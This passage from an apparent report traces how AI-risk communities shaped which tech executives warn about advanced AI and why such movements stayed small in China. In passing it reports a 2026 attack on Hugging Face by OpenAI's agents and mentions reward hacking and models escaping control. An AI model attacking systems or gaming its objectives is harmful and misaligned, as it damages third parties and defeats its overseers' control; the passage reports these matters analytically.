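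The circle's most lasting contribution was probably a way of describing the problem. An engineer who sees a program exploit a badly written objective may regard it as a bug, while someone who has read Bostrom may see it as a small example of something that could kill everyone. Altman's Stanford anecdote is an example of the second view. The phrases he used, such as "recursive self-improvement", let him refer in a few words to a long argument that he could expect some readers to know.

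By 2024 those readers included much of Silicon Valley. Patrick Collison, who heads the payments company Stripe and was also among the people Altman thanked in 2015, listed the works that he thought covered the major ideas influential there. The Scholar's Stage, a blog by the essayist Tanner Greer, reproduces the list as a "vague tech canon". Three of its 46 entries come from the core of the AI-risk tradition: LessWrong, Alexander's blog and *Superintelligence*. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase added Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Greer doubts that the average founder has read everything on the list, but thinks founders expect one another to have something intelligent to say about such books over dinner. Far more people learn the vocabulary of these books this way than come to believe their arguments.

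Funding mattered most early on, when the sums were small. A few hundred thousand dollars kept Yudkowsky's institute and its conference going when hardly anyone else would pay for either, and Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel through the conference. By the time Open Philanthropy offered OpenAI $30 million, other rich people were already paying for AGI research, and the grant mainly gave Karnofsky influence at OpenAI.

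The networks also supplied recruits. Christiano had written for LessWrong before he joined OpenAI, and Brundage took up Bostrom's questions as a doctoral student. People like them were already looking for work on AI risk when the companies began to offer it, so a founder who wanted a safety team could hire people who already cared about the problem instead of persuading others to care.

Finally, the networks put people in touch with others who took AI risk seriously. Such people were hard to find elsewhere in 2015, when leading AI researchers were comparing these fears to Frankenstein. Open Philanthropy wrote that one benefit it hoped to gain from partnering with a leading lab was "raising the general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. A researcher who might have kept quiet about the risks at a university could discuss them at OpenAI, where a director visited about once a week to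 encourage work on them.

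## Do these ties explain which American executives warn about AI?

Among ten of the industry's best-known figures, all five with strong ties to the three networks have warned about advanced AI, and none of the other five has. But the five who warn also have similar jobs, and all of them have been part of DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Ten executives compared

In the table, a tie is strong if money, a job or a board seat passed, in connection with AI, between the networks and either the person or a company the person co-founded. It is weak if the person has only engaged publicly with the networks' people or ideas. "None" means no such contact is on record, though there may have been some. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded to reduce existential risk, counts as part of the networks.

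An executive "warns" if, in 2025 or 2026, they said that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, or backed a slowdown for that reason. An executive "rejects" if they argued publicly against such warnings. Those who did neither are "neutral", even if they support some safety rules.

| Executive | Tie to the networks | Risk talk in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Strong: advised Open Philanthropy; Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Warns |
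| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Strong: OpenAI took Open Philanthropy's grant and gave Karnofsky a board seat | Warns, mainly from September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Strong: gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 | Warns |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | Strong: spoke at the Singularity Summit; Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind | Warns |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Strong, but only through DeepMind, which he co-founded | Warns |
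| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Weak: spoke at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017 | Rejects |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Weak: named Kurzweil as a "patron saint" of his 2023 manifesto | Rejects |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | None concerning AI | Neutral |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | None | Neutral |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | None | Rejects |

Not all ten are American. Hassabis is British and works in London. Suleyman is British too, but works for an American company. LeCun comes from France and left Meta to start a company in Paris.

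Several of the executives published manifestos in 2026, which made their positions unusually easy to identify. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had, within five weeks, each made a detailed written case for regulating the most advanced models. Nadella counts as neutral because he praised Hassabis's proposal. Suleyman said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape its makers' control.

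In June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, 2025). They disagreed largely about jobs, but Huang also complained that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied wanting to control the industry and told an interviewer that being called a "doomer" made him very angry, according to Fortune (2025).

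If five of the ten names were drawn at random, the chance of picking exactly the five who warn would be 1 in 252. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because these people are famous partly for their views on AI, and the five who warn are not independent of one another. The table is closer to comparing two companies with the rest of the industry than to comparing ten separate people.

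Occupation could explain the same pattern. All five who warn built companies to develop the most capable AI they could, while Huang sells chips and Andreessen invests. Someone who watches a new model every few months may become worried without Bostrom's influence. But Zuckerberg also runs a frontier AI company, and LeCun has spent decades trying to build machines with human-level intelligence. Neither warns or has a strong tie. They are only two people, but their cases suggest that building AI is not enough by itself to make someone warn about it.

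The result also depends on how ties are coded. Thiel was the first outside investor in Facebook and sat on its board until 2022, and Moskovitz co-founded the company, so Zuckerberg worked for years with two of the networks' most important funders. The table excludes those relationships because they had nothing to do with AI. Under a looser rule, Zuckerberg would have a strong tie and be an exception to the pattern.

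Business interests also match the two camps. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) contrasts Huang and Zuckerberg, who defend the free circulation of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with OpenAI and Anthropic, which ask the government to support tools for slowing AI development. Nvidia gains when more people run models, whoever made them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from rules that burdened open ones. OpenAI is harder to place, because Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists it among the companies that Huang rallied behind a letter supporting open models.

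Altman's early contact with the networks also cannot explain why his position kept changing. After his alarmed posts of 2015, he asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, and he published a cheerful essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. By the fall of 2026 he was calling for limits again. His early contact was the same throughout, so at most it explains why he had an argument for limits ready when he wanted one.

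### Thiel, Hinton and Bengio

Peter Thiel had a strong tie as an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, but he now rejects the warnings. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist would gain power by promising to save people from catastrophes such as dangerous AI, and he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant. Thiel fears technological stagnation and a world government strong enough to make it permanent. Stopping AI everywhere would probably require such a government. Counting Thiel, who isn't in the table, five of the six people with strong ties warn about AI.

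Thiel probably joined because he already shared the movement's original hope for the Singularity. He did not come to share its later fear, despite years of contact with the people who felt it most. His case is good evidence that people can form these ties because of views they already hold, and that the ties don't always change those views.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, were late to worry about its risks. Both are based in Canada and neither runs a large AI company, so their cases are evidence about how people come to worry rather than how American executives behave.

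Hinton quit Google in 2023 over fears about safety (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). He gave technical reasons. A thousand copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share everything they learned by combining the changes to their internal connections, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly through language. He was also struck that language models knew so much more than any person, even though the models had far fewer connections than a human brain.

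Hinton had known about the networks' arguments long before he began to campaign. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom includes a conversation with Hinton, who did not expect human-level AI before 2070. By 2023, he thought it could be close. So knowing Bostrom's ideas had not been enough to make him campaign, and he changed his mind mostly because of the technology.

Bengio came to worry about the risks of AI in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI, with money from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. His worry came before this funding, but anyone who coded his ties in 2026 would record a strong tie and a strong warning, and might conclude that the tie had caused the warning.

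Bengio also had some contact with these networks before 2023. In January 2017 he, Hassabis and LeCun sat on the same panel about human-level AI at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Asilomar, California. This contact may therefore have influenced him after a long delay, as it did Karnofsky.

The technology doesn't convince everyone either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. He knows the models as well as they do and had heard the same arguments. But he thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to design safe objectives into whatever replaces them. The three men disagree mainly about how close today's methods are to real intelligence and how hard such a system would be to control, and contact with effective altruists doesn't settle either question.

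Surveys extend the comparison beyond famous people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety vocabulary and what they believed about the danger. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 15% of those familiar with the term.

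Another correlation in the survey was weaker. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals lead to the same intermediate aims, were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share only about 5% of their variation, so most of the disagreement must come from something else. The survey also can't show whether learning about the idea changed experts' views or whether experts who were already worried were more likely to learn about it.

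Worry about AI is common among researchers, most of whom have never belonged to the networks. Smith cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The mean was between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave very high estimates. These researchers may still have picked up the networks' ideas secondhand.

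### TESCREAL and the culture of AI safety

The boldest version of the network explanation comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argued that a family of seven ideologies drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for:

- transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance human beings;
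- Extropianism, the optimistic movement to which several early singularitarians belonged;
- singularitarianism;
- Cosmism, which looks forward to humanity's spread through space;
- Rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres rely mainly on historical evidence, tracing ideas, people and money from one movement to the next and on to the AI companies. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, dates the movement to the early 1990s, traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, and connects it to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive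 in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use talk of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety, instead of one system meant to do everything.

The three companies' founding ties fit the historical part of this argument well, but the claim about present motives is harder to prove. Globaia, which has produced a guide to the paper, writes in a summary that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies accepts all their views. That makes the thesis more plausible but harder to test, because someone who has never heard of Cosmism can still count as evidence for its influence.

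Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, makes a more useful objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. The two do share assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

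The TESCREAL thesis could therefore explain why so many people in Silicon Valley argue about superintelligence, but it can't explain which of them fear it. Andreessen and Amodei both belong in the TESCREAL bundle, yet they disagree sharply about the risk. The thesis might better explain differences between countries. Chinese founders might lack both the fear and the extravagant hope if few of them share the bundle's assumptions.

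Brennan also objects that Torres treats people who accept one belief in the bundle as if they accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and they don't need to care about trillions of future people to do so. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has an ordinary reason to want to prevent it. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about the facts, such as how soon dangerous AI might arrive.

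*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is a narrower study of how the networks pass on their beliefs. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines how the community forms through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

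They illustrate the process with an imaginary student, who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Each step makes the next one more likely. The process involves both influence and selection, because the group teaches students what to worry about and career advice then leads those who are convinced to the companies.

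These ties explain the staff's warnings better than the executives'. Altman and Musk did not get into AI through a student group. But a chief executive who hires hundreds of people who did will hear about the danger constantly, and may lose them by ignoring it. The staff letter of July 2026 on slowing automated AI development began with 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and had more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included employees of Meta, whose chief executive has no tie to the networks and does not warn about AI.

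Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and largely left out parallel ones, such as AI ethics researchers, so their study has no comparison group. It shows how people worried about AI might find support and careers, but not how many would have worried without the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says the study also raises the possibility of an intellectual monoculture, in which members trust one another's judgment too readily. It proposes that the field document its claims more openly so that outsiders can challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

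Some of the field's technical terms also have a lineage. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, to earlier thought experiments. It links "negative side effects" to Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a loophole in its objective, to scenarios by Yudkowsky. The problems do resemble these thought experiments, but engineers also find such loopholes by accident, as Altman did at Stanford.

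### Why the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true

Critics sometimes argue that fears about AI are mistaken because of where they came from. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI risk, records several such arguments. One speaker attributed the fear to male anxiety about status, another compared it to religion, and others blamed fiction. Even if any of them is right about why people are afraid, AI could still be dangerous.

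Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. The origin of a belief does matter, though, when someone's opinion is being used as evidence. The question is how much more likely the person would be to warn if the danger were real than if it were not:

weight of a warning = chance of warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of warning if it is not

As a hypothetical example, if a lifelong member of a worried community would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning would have a weight of 1 (90/90), and a listener would learn nothing about the danger from it. A skeptical outsider might warn 40% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, which gives a weight of 4 (40/10). A listener who began with a 10% belief in the danger, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%, after hearing the outsider's warning.

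This is why Hinton's change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who has always believed in the danger. It is also why the agreement among the five executives who warn about AI is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The same caution applies to reassurances, since Huang would have a commercial reason to play down the danger whether or not it existed.

The discount applies only to claims taken on someone's word. Good's argument about machines that design better machines is as strong as its premises, whoever repeats it. The discount also doesn't apply to events such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened regardless of what the agents' developers had read.

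### Loyalty and reach in late 2026

The Hugging Face attack was a kind of natural experiment, because the whole industry learned about it at around the same time. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Other tech leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). If people learned from their networks how to interpret such an event, one would expect roughly this split. But the labs also had more direct evidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the attack, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed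 for much longer.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

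They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The proposal clearly builds on Altman's 2015 posts, which asked for human approval of each round of self-improvement. It differs from Bostrom's program in one respect. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

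The proposal is mixed evidence of sincerity. It does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs comply, or any penalty. Brockman has also been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). But OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. That combination of fear and ambition goes back to OpenAI's founding emails.

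People who shared the networks' ideas did not always support Anthropic, the company closest to those networks. On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The organizers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

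One of the signatories was Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. He would have been unlikely to sign if the networks mainly protected their members. He and Amodei share much of their intellectual lineage and a fear of self-improving AI, but they disagree about whether someone with that fear should build it. A shared lineage can therefore predict that someone will warn about AI without predicting how they will respond to the risk.

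*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, but that number is weak evidence of how far the fear has spread. The signatories include Torres; the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime critic of predictions of AI doom; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The statement mentions that Anthropic warns about losing control of AI, but people can sign without agreeing with the warning. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could sign because they object to one company's power or to its use of fear to market itself. None of the ten executives in the table is among the signatories listed on the statement's website.

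## Why did these movements stay small in China?

Effective altruism stayed small in China partly because effective altruists decided not to recruit there. Chinese law also restricts foreign nonprofits, and for years hardly anyone in China offered a paid job in AI safety. People who know both countries often say that altruism has a bad reputation in China, but the evidence is mostly personal impressions. The singularitarians had university posts and public money in China before DeepMind was founded, but they left no lasting movement either.

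### How small they were

In 2018, the effective altruist careers organization 80,000 Hours first published *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide that mentions a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese speakers and local meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei.

Student groups were smaller still. An effective altruism fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus began in September 2022 and stopped after two semesters. It had 12 participants in its last semester, nine of whom attended every meeting. About four took or tried out a pledge to give away part of their income, and one seriously considered a career in AI safety.

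In 2023 the LessWrong user Lao Mein guessed in *AI Safety in China* that 10 to 20 people had AI safety jobs in the country, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. Lao Mein also guessed that fewer than 10 people worked on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Lao Mein was trying to enter the field after one semester of graduate study, and gave no method for the estimates.

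That number is out of date. AI safety has grown in China much faster than the three networks have. Concordia AI, an organization in Beijing, has published surveys since 2023 that describe safety research at Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other places. There seems to be no newer headcount to compare with Lao Mein's. A new count of safety researchers would also measure something different, because a professor who tests language models for dangerous behavior may have no tie to effective altruism or LessWrong.

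Concordia (安远) does have such a tie through Brian Tse, who founded it in 2020 after an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom directed. In 2023, Lao Mein considered it the only significant AI safety group in China, but complained that it did nothing but build up the field. In 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Concordia presents itself as an AI safety organization and does not mention effective altruism in its name or pitch. Lao Mein recommended roughly the same approach to others.

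Public counts also miss people who prefer not to be counted. Manifund's *EA Community Building Initiative in China* is a charity crowdfunding page to raise $70,000 for an organization that withholds its name. The organization writes about effective altruism for Chinese readers and forms local groups from those who respond. Most of its money comes from wealthy people in China. It is unclear whether other groups like it exist.

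### Effective altruists chose not to recruit

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2018 that effective altruists should not rush to translate their ideas into other languages, and least of all into languages such as Chinese, Russian and Arabic. He had four reasons:

1. First impressions are nearly irreversible. 80,000 Hours had once promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Years later, many people still thought this was its main advice.
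2. The ideas are hard to translate, and a bad translation could put people off for years.
3. Much of the English material was out of date. It dwelt on donations to charities in poor countries, while the movement's leaders had come to care more about global catastrophes and new technologies.
4. A few committed people achieve more than a crowd who have merely heard of the movement. Someone who puts in ten times the effort, and uses it ten times as well, has 100 times the effect.

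Some Chinese translations of the movements' terms had unwanted associations. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that suggests great self-sacrifice. According to 80,000 Hours, the name also sounded foreign and resembled that of a political ideology, which the government might not like. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*.

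These movements also faced a political danger in China. According to the guide, the one-party state is wary of outside groups that seek change from below, and a blacklisted organization could hardly recover. A clumsy campaign might therefore have kept every later group out of the country.

Todd wanted Chinese authors to create a local movement from scratch. He asked readers to imagine what the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, would have written if he were Chinese. Such an author might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for others around 400 BC, instead of Peter Singer. The work would begin with conversations among people who already knew one another. They would start writing materials only once the group had about 100 people, and would test these privately before publishing anything.

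This plan made growth depend on people who were very scarce in China. One objection was that a movement without publicity cannot find its first members. Todd answered it by citing a survey in which personal referral was the most common way into effective altruism. But most of the people surveyed lived where there were already members to refer them, and personal referral is slow in a city with only five effective altruists.

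In its guide, 80,000 Hours thought efforts to build a broad community of Chinese effective altruists were likely to be unhelpful, and did not make one a priority. It called instead for at least 10 people in the movement with good knowledge of China, and a wider network of over 100 within two years. They would advise Western organizations and make contact with Chinese experts.

The restraint is well documented because the people who practiced it published their reasons, but its effect is harder to establish. Sasha Cooper, a donor who commented on the Manifund page, thought a "single speculative, outdated" post by Todd had held back community building in China. Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd about starting from personal contact. Todd later became more favorable to expansion and regretted not stressing the importance of eventually reaching new languages.

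Some translation did go ahead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user gpcn credited the growing group of people working on China and global priorities with helping to publish Chinese editions of *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Both books treat AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Even so, gpcn advised against broad outreach, so the policy changed little.

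The policy also did not apply to the rationalists, who could translate whatever they liked. Russian volunteers translated their work on a large scale. LessWrong's *Translations into other languages* lists a Russian site devoted to rationalist essays and a full translation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the long novel through which Yudkowsky reached many young readers. A commenter on *AI Safety in China* blamed the lack of Chinese activity almost entirely on the language barrier. But Yudkowsky's novel already had a well-reviewed Chinese translation by 2023, and no visible movement had formed around it. Lao Mein, who found the book excruciating in a Chinese context, begged people not to translate it and was apparently unaware that a translation existed.

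The effective altruists' restraint complicates the lineage explanation. If a network deliberately stays out of a country, its absence is weak evidence about whether people there would have accepted its ideas, and nobody tested that in China.

### Law and campus politics

Under a law in force since January 2017, foreign nonprofits in China answer to the Ministry of Public Security, need a Chinese official body as a sponsor, and may not raise funds in the country. American effective altruism grew through independent charities that collect donations, pay staff and support student groups, and the law makes such organizations difficult to run. This is the best documented of the proposed causes, because the rules are public.

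The organizer of the Shanghai fellowship was similarly cautious, avoiding the phrase "effective altruism" in advertisements and choosing names and meeting places with care. The committee that approves student clubs was friendly but never approved the group. It raised concerns about foreign influence because of the group's connections to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and pressed the group to meet off campus or merge with an existing club. Some members wanted to continue after the organizer left, but the organizer discouraged them, fearing that others would misinterpret them in a place where people have to be careful.

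This was one club on an unusual campus where students spend up to two semesters abroad, and their absence alone might have ended the club. The case still shows how official caution and the movement's own caution reinforce each other. No official banned the group, but its founder decided that continuing was unwise.

Restrictions on organizing explain the lack of a movement better than they explain a lack of interest in AI risk. Concordia operates openly in Beijing, and researchers at state universities publish on the safety of advanced AI. A group that offers technical expertise to companies and officials can evidently operate more freely than one that teaches students a new way to live.

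### Does altruism put people off?

Lao Mein gave a cultural explanation, writing that effective altruism was a "toxic brand" in China because of the idea of altruism itself. Lao Mein's Chinese acquaintances thought it childish to go to college to change the world. Working extra hard at a job earned respect, but volunteering for a charity suggested that your time was worthless.

Commenters gave different reasons for this attitude. One thought that most Chinese families remembered being duped by sophisticated people who claimed to be morally superior. Another distrusted people who proclaim their altruism and pointed to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud had become public a few months earlier. These explanations could apply to many countries. Bankman-Fried also damaged the movement in America, where it was already much larger.

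None of this is based on a survey. Lao Mein promised a longer post with citations, and readers complained about the lack of evidence. Someone who had left China in 2015 replied that many young Chinese people value equality and altruism. They also reported that an interview about AI safety in the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. In Shanghai, 11 of the 12 fellows said they would definitely recommend the program. This shows that a group could find willing members once someone invited them, but the fellows had chosen to join and some came from abroad, so their enthusiasm isn't evidence of what Chinese students in general think.

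Lao Mein also writes that AI safety was less weird in China than in the West, that colleagues found it interesting, and that Chinese elites "think like engineers and tend to take ideas seriously". If so, a dislike of altruism could explain why effective altruism failed to spread, but it would not explain why founders of AI companies, who talk openly about building AGI, rarely warn about it, since an executive can fear losing control of a machine without wanting to help strangers.

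### Jobs and money

When Lao Mein described AI risk to coworkers, they usually said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid well, and then went back to work. People who respond this way are not rejecting the argument, and many Americans also entered the field only when it offered salaries.

Lao Mein recalled starting pay of $100,000 or more for the best machine learning graduates from the best Chinese universities, and around $30,000 for competent graduates of other schools. At $100,000 each, 20 researchers would earn $2 million a year, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI would have paid them for 15 years. These figures are rough and leave out a laboratory's other costs, but they suggest that effective altruists could have funded the field in China with the amounts they were already spending in California.

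The shortage of jobs was partly a result of the other causes. Foreign funders faced legal limits and advice to go slowly, while Chinese companies had no movement pressing them to hire. Lao Mein knew of one small technical group whose founder paid for everything himself or herself and could not navigate the Western grant system. Some funders also wanted safety researchers to promise never to work on making AI more capable, a condition that Lao Mein said Chinese researchers found repugnant. Such a promise would have hurt researchers' careers anywhere with few other safety jobs.

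These observations come from one person's workplace and acquaintances, but they are more believable than the claims about national character because they don't depend on China being unusual. People who have to support their parents and compete for jobs seldom build a career in a field with 20 jobs.

### The singularitarians in Wuhan and Xiamen

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who hoped to build artificial brains, moved from Utah to Wuhan University in 2006. He later directed an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University until he retired in 2010. He had a budget of about 10.5 million yuan for a "China-Brain Project".

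In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, de Garis predicted that a dispute over whether to build godlike machines would lead to a war that killed billions. "Cosmists" would fight to build the machines and "Terrans" would fight to prevent it. A Chinese university had thus employed someone who publicly predicted an AI catastrophe before Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel.

Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who once employed Legg, worked with the Xiamen laboratory. He and de Garis held a summer school on AGI there in 2009. Goertzel later settled in Hong Kong, where he developed his AGI software at Hong Kong Polytechnic University with support from the city's government. He also became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. The international AGI conference he had helped start met at Peking University in the summer of 2013.

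Chinese students and researchers therefore had direct access to singularitarians. Little came of it, perhaps because the visitors taught in English and left nothing for outsiders to join when their research projects or appointments ended. The conference also moves every year, and went to Quebec in 2014. Lao Mein wrote in a reply to a commenter that "there is no Chinese Eliezer Yudkowsky." Yudkowsky had a permanent website, a stock of essays and donors who paid for an institute.

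The message differed too. Goertzel wanted to build AGI and thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerated its dangers, so any followers he won in Xiamen or Hong Kong would have tried to build it too. De Garis did predict disaster, but he offered students who believed him no research program for avoiding it and little to do beyond choosing a side, and he leaned toward the Cosmists himself.

Legg also came out of Goertzel's circle, but he found backers for DeepMind through the Singularity Summit. His career suggests that contact with singularitarian ideas can matter a great deal when investors and colleagues nearby share them. Researchers in Xiamen in 2009 had the ideas and a grant to build an artificial brain, but they had no similar group of investors and colleagues around them.

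### The translators of 2026

In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) welcomed three recent efforts to explain AI safety and rationalist philosophy to Chinese readers: Babel Translation, a new project announced on LessWrong; Thoughts Memo, a translator on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu; and "Please Give Them a Chance", a post about China, rationalism and AI safety. These efforts reverse the advice of 2018, at least for written work, by putting public translation first, whether or not a community follows.

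alkjash, who moved from China to the United States at the age of four, expects four cultural differences to get in the way:

- Chinese social media is full of heavily filtered images and reaches into every part of life, in a style that Westerners find repellent.
- Shame and "face" are the main means of enforcing good behavior.
- People assume that others are out to get them, and they value strength and competence over kindness.
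- Nationalism draws on a sense of insecurity about a century of humiliation by foreign powers.

The last two seem the most serious for a translator, because a cynical reader will question the foreigners' motives and a nationalist reader may already have decided what they are. alkjash hopes better communication will lay the groundwork for an international pause in AI development, but after the Chinese foreign ministry's response to Amodei in September, a reader in Beijing could easily take an essay on AI risk for part of an American campaign to slow China down.

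alkjash labels all this "intuitions and anecdotes", drawn largely from immigrants of an older generation and from Chinese dramas, games and web novels. The claim is also modest in size. It puts the typical person in China about one standard deviation away from the Western middle-class circle that alkjash knows.

A shift of that size can matter more than it sounds, because movements recruit unusual people. Suppose trust in strangers who talk about saving the world follows a bell curve in both China and the West, with the Chinese average one standard deviation lower. Suppose also that people join only if their trust is at least two standard deviations above the Western average. Then about 2.3% of people in the West would qualify, compared with about 0.13% of people in China, a share 17 times smaller. But 0.13% of 1.4 billion is still nearly two million people. On these invented assumptions,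 culture could make a Chinese movement far smaller than an American one, but it would not come close to explaining a WeChat group of 100.

The translators are also writing for a country where the subject is already discussed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The phrase is I. J. Good's, and the movements that popularized it had almost no members in China. Chinese AI companies may have absorbed less of the argument. jacquesthibs has the impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in AGI but have not taken in the idea of artificial superintelligence, the part of the argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom spent decades writing about.

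## What have China's AI founders read and heard about superintelligence?

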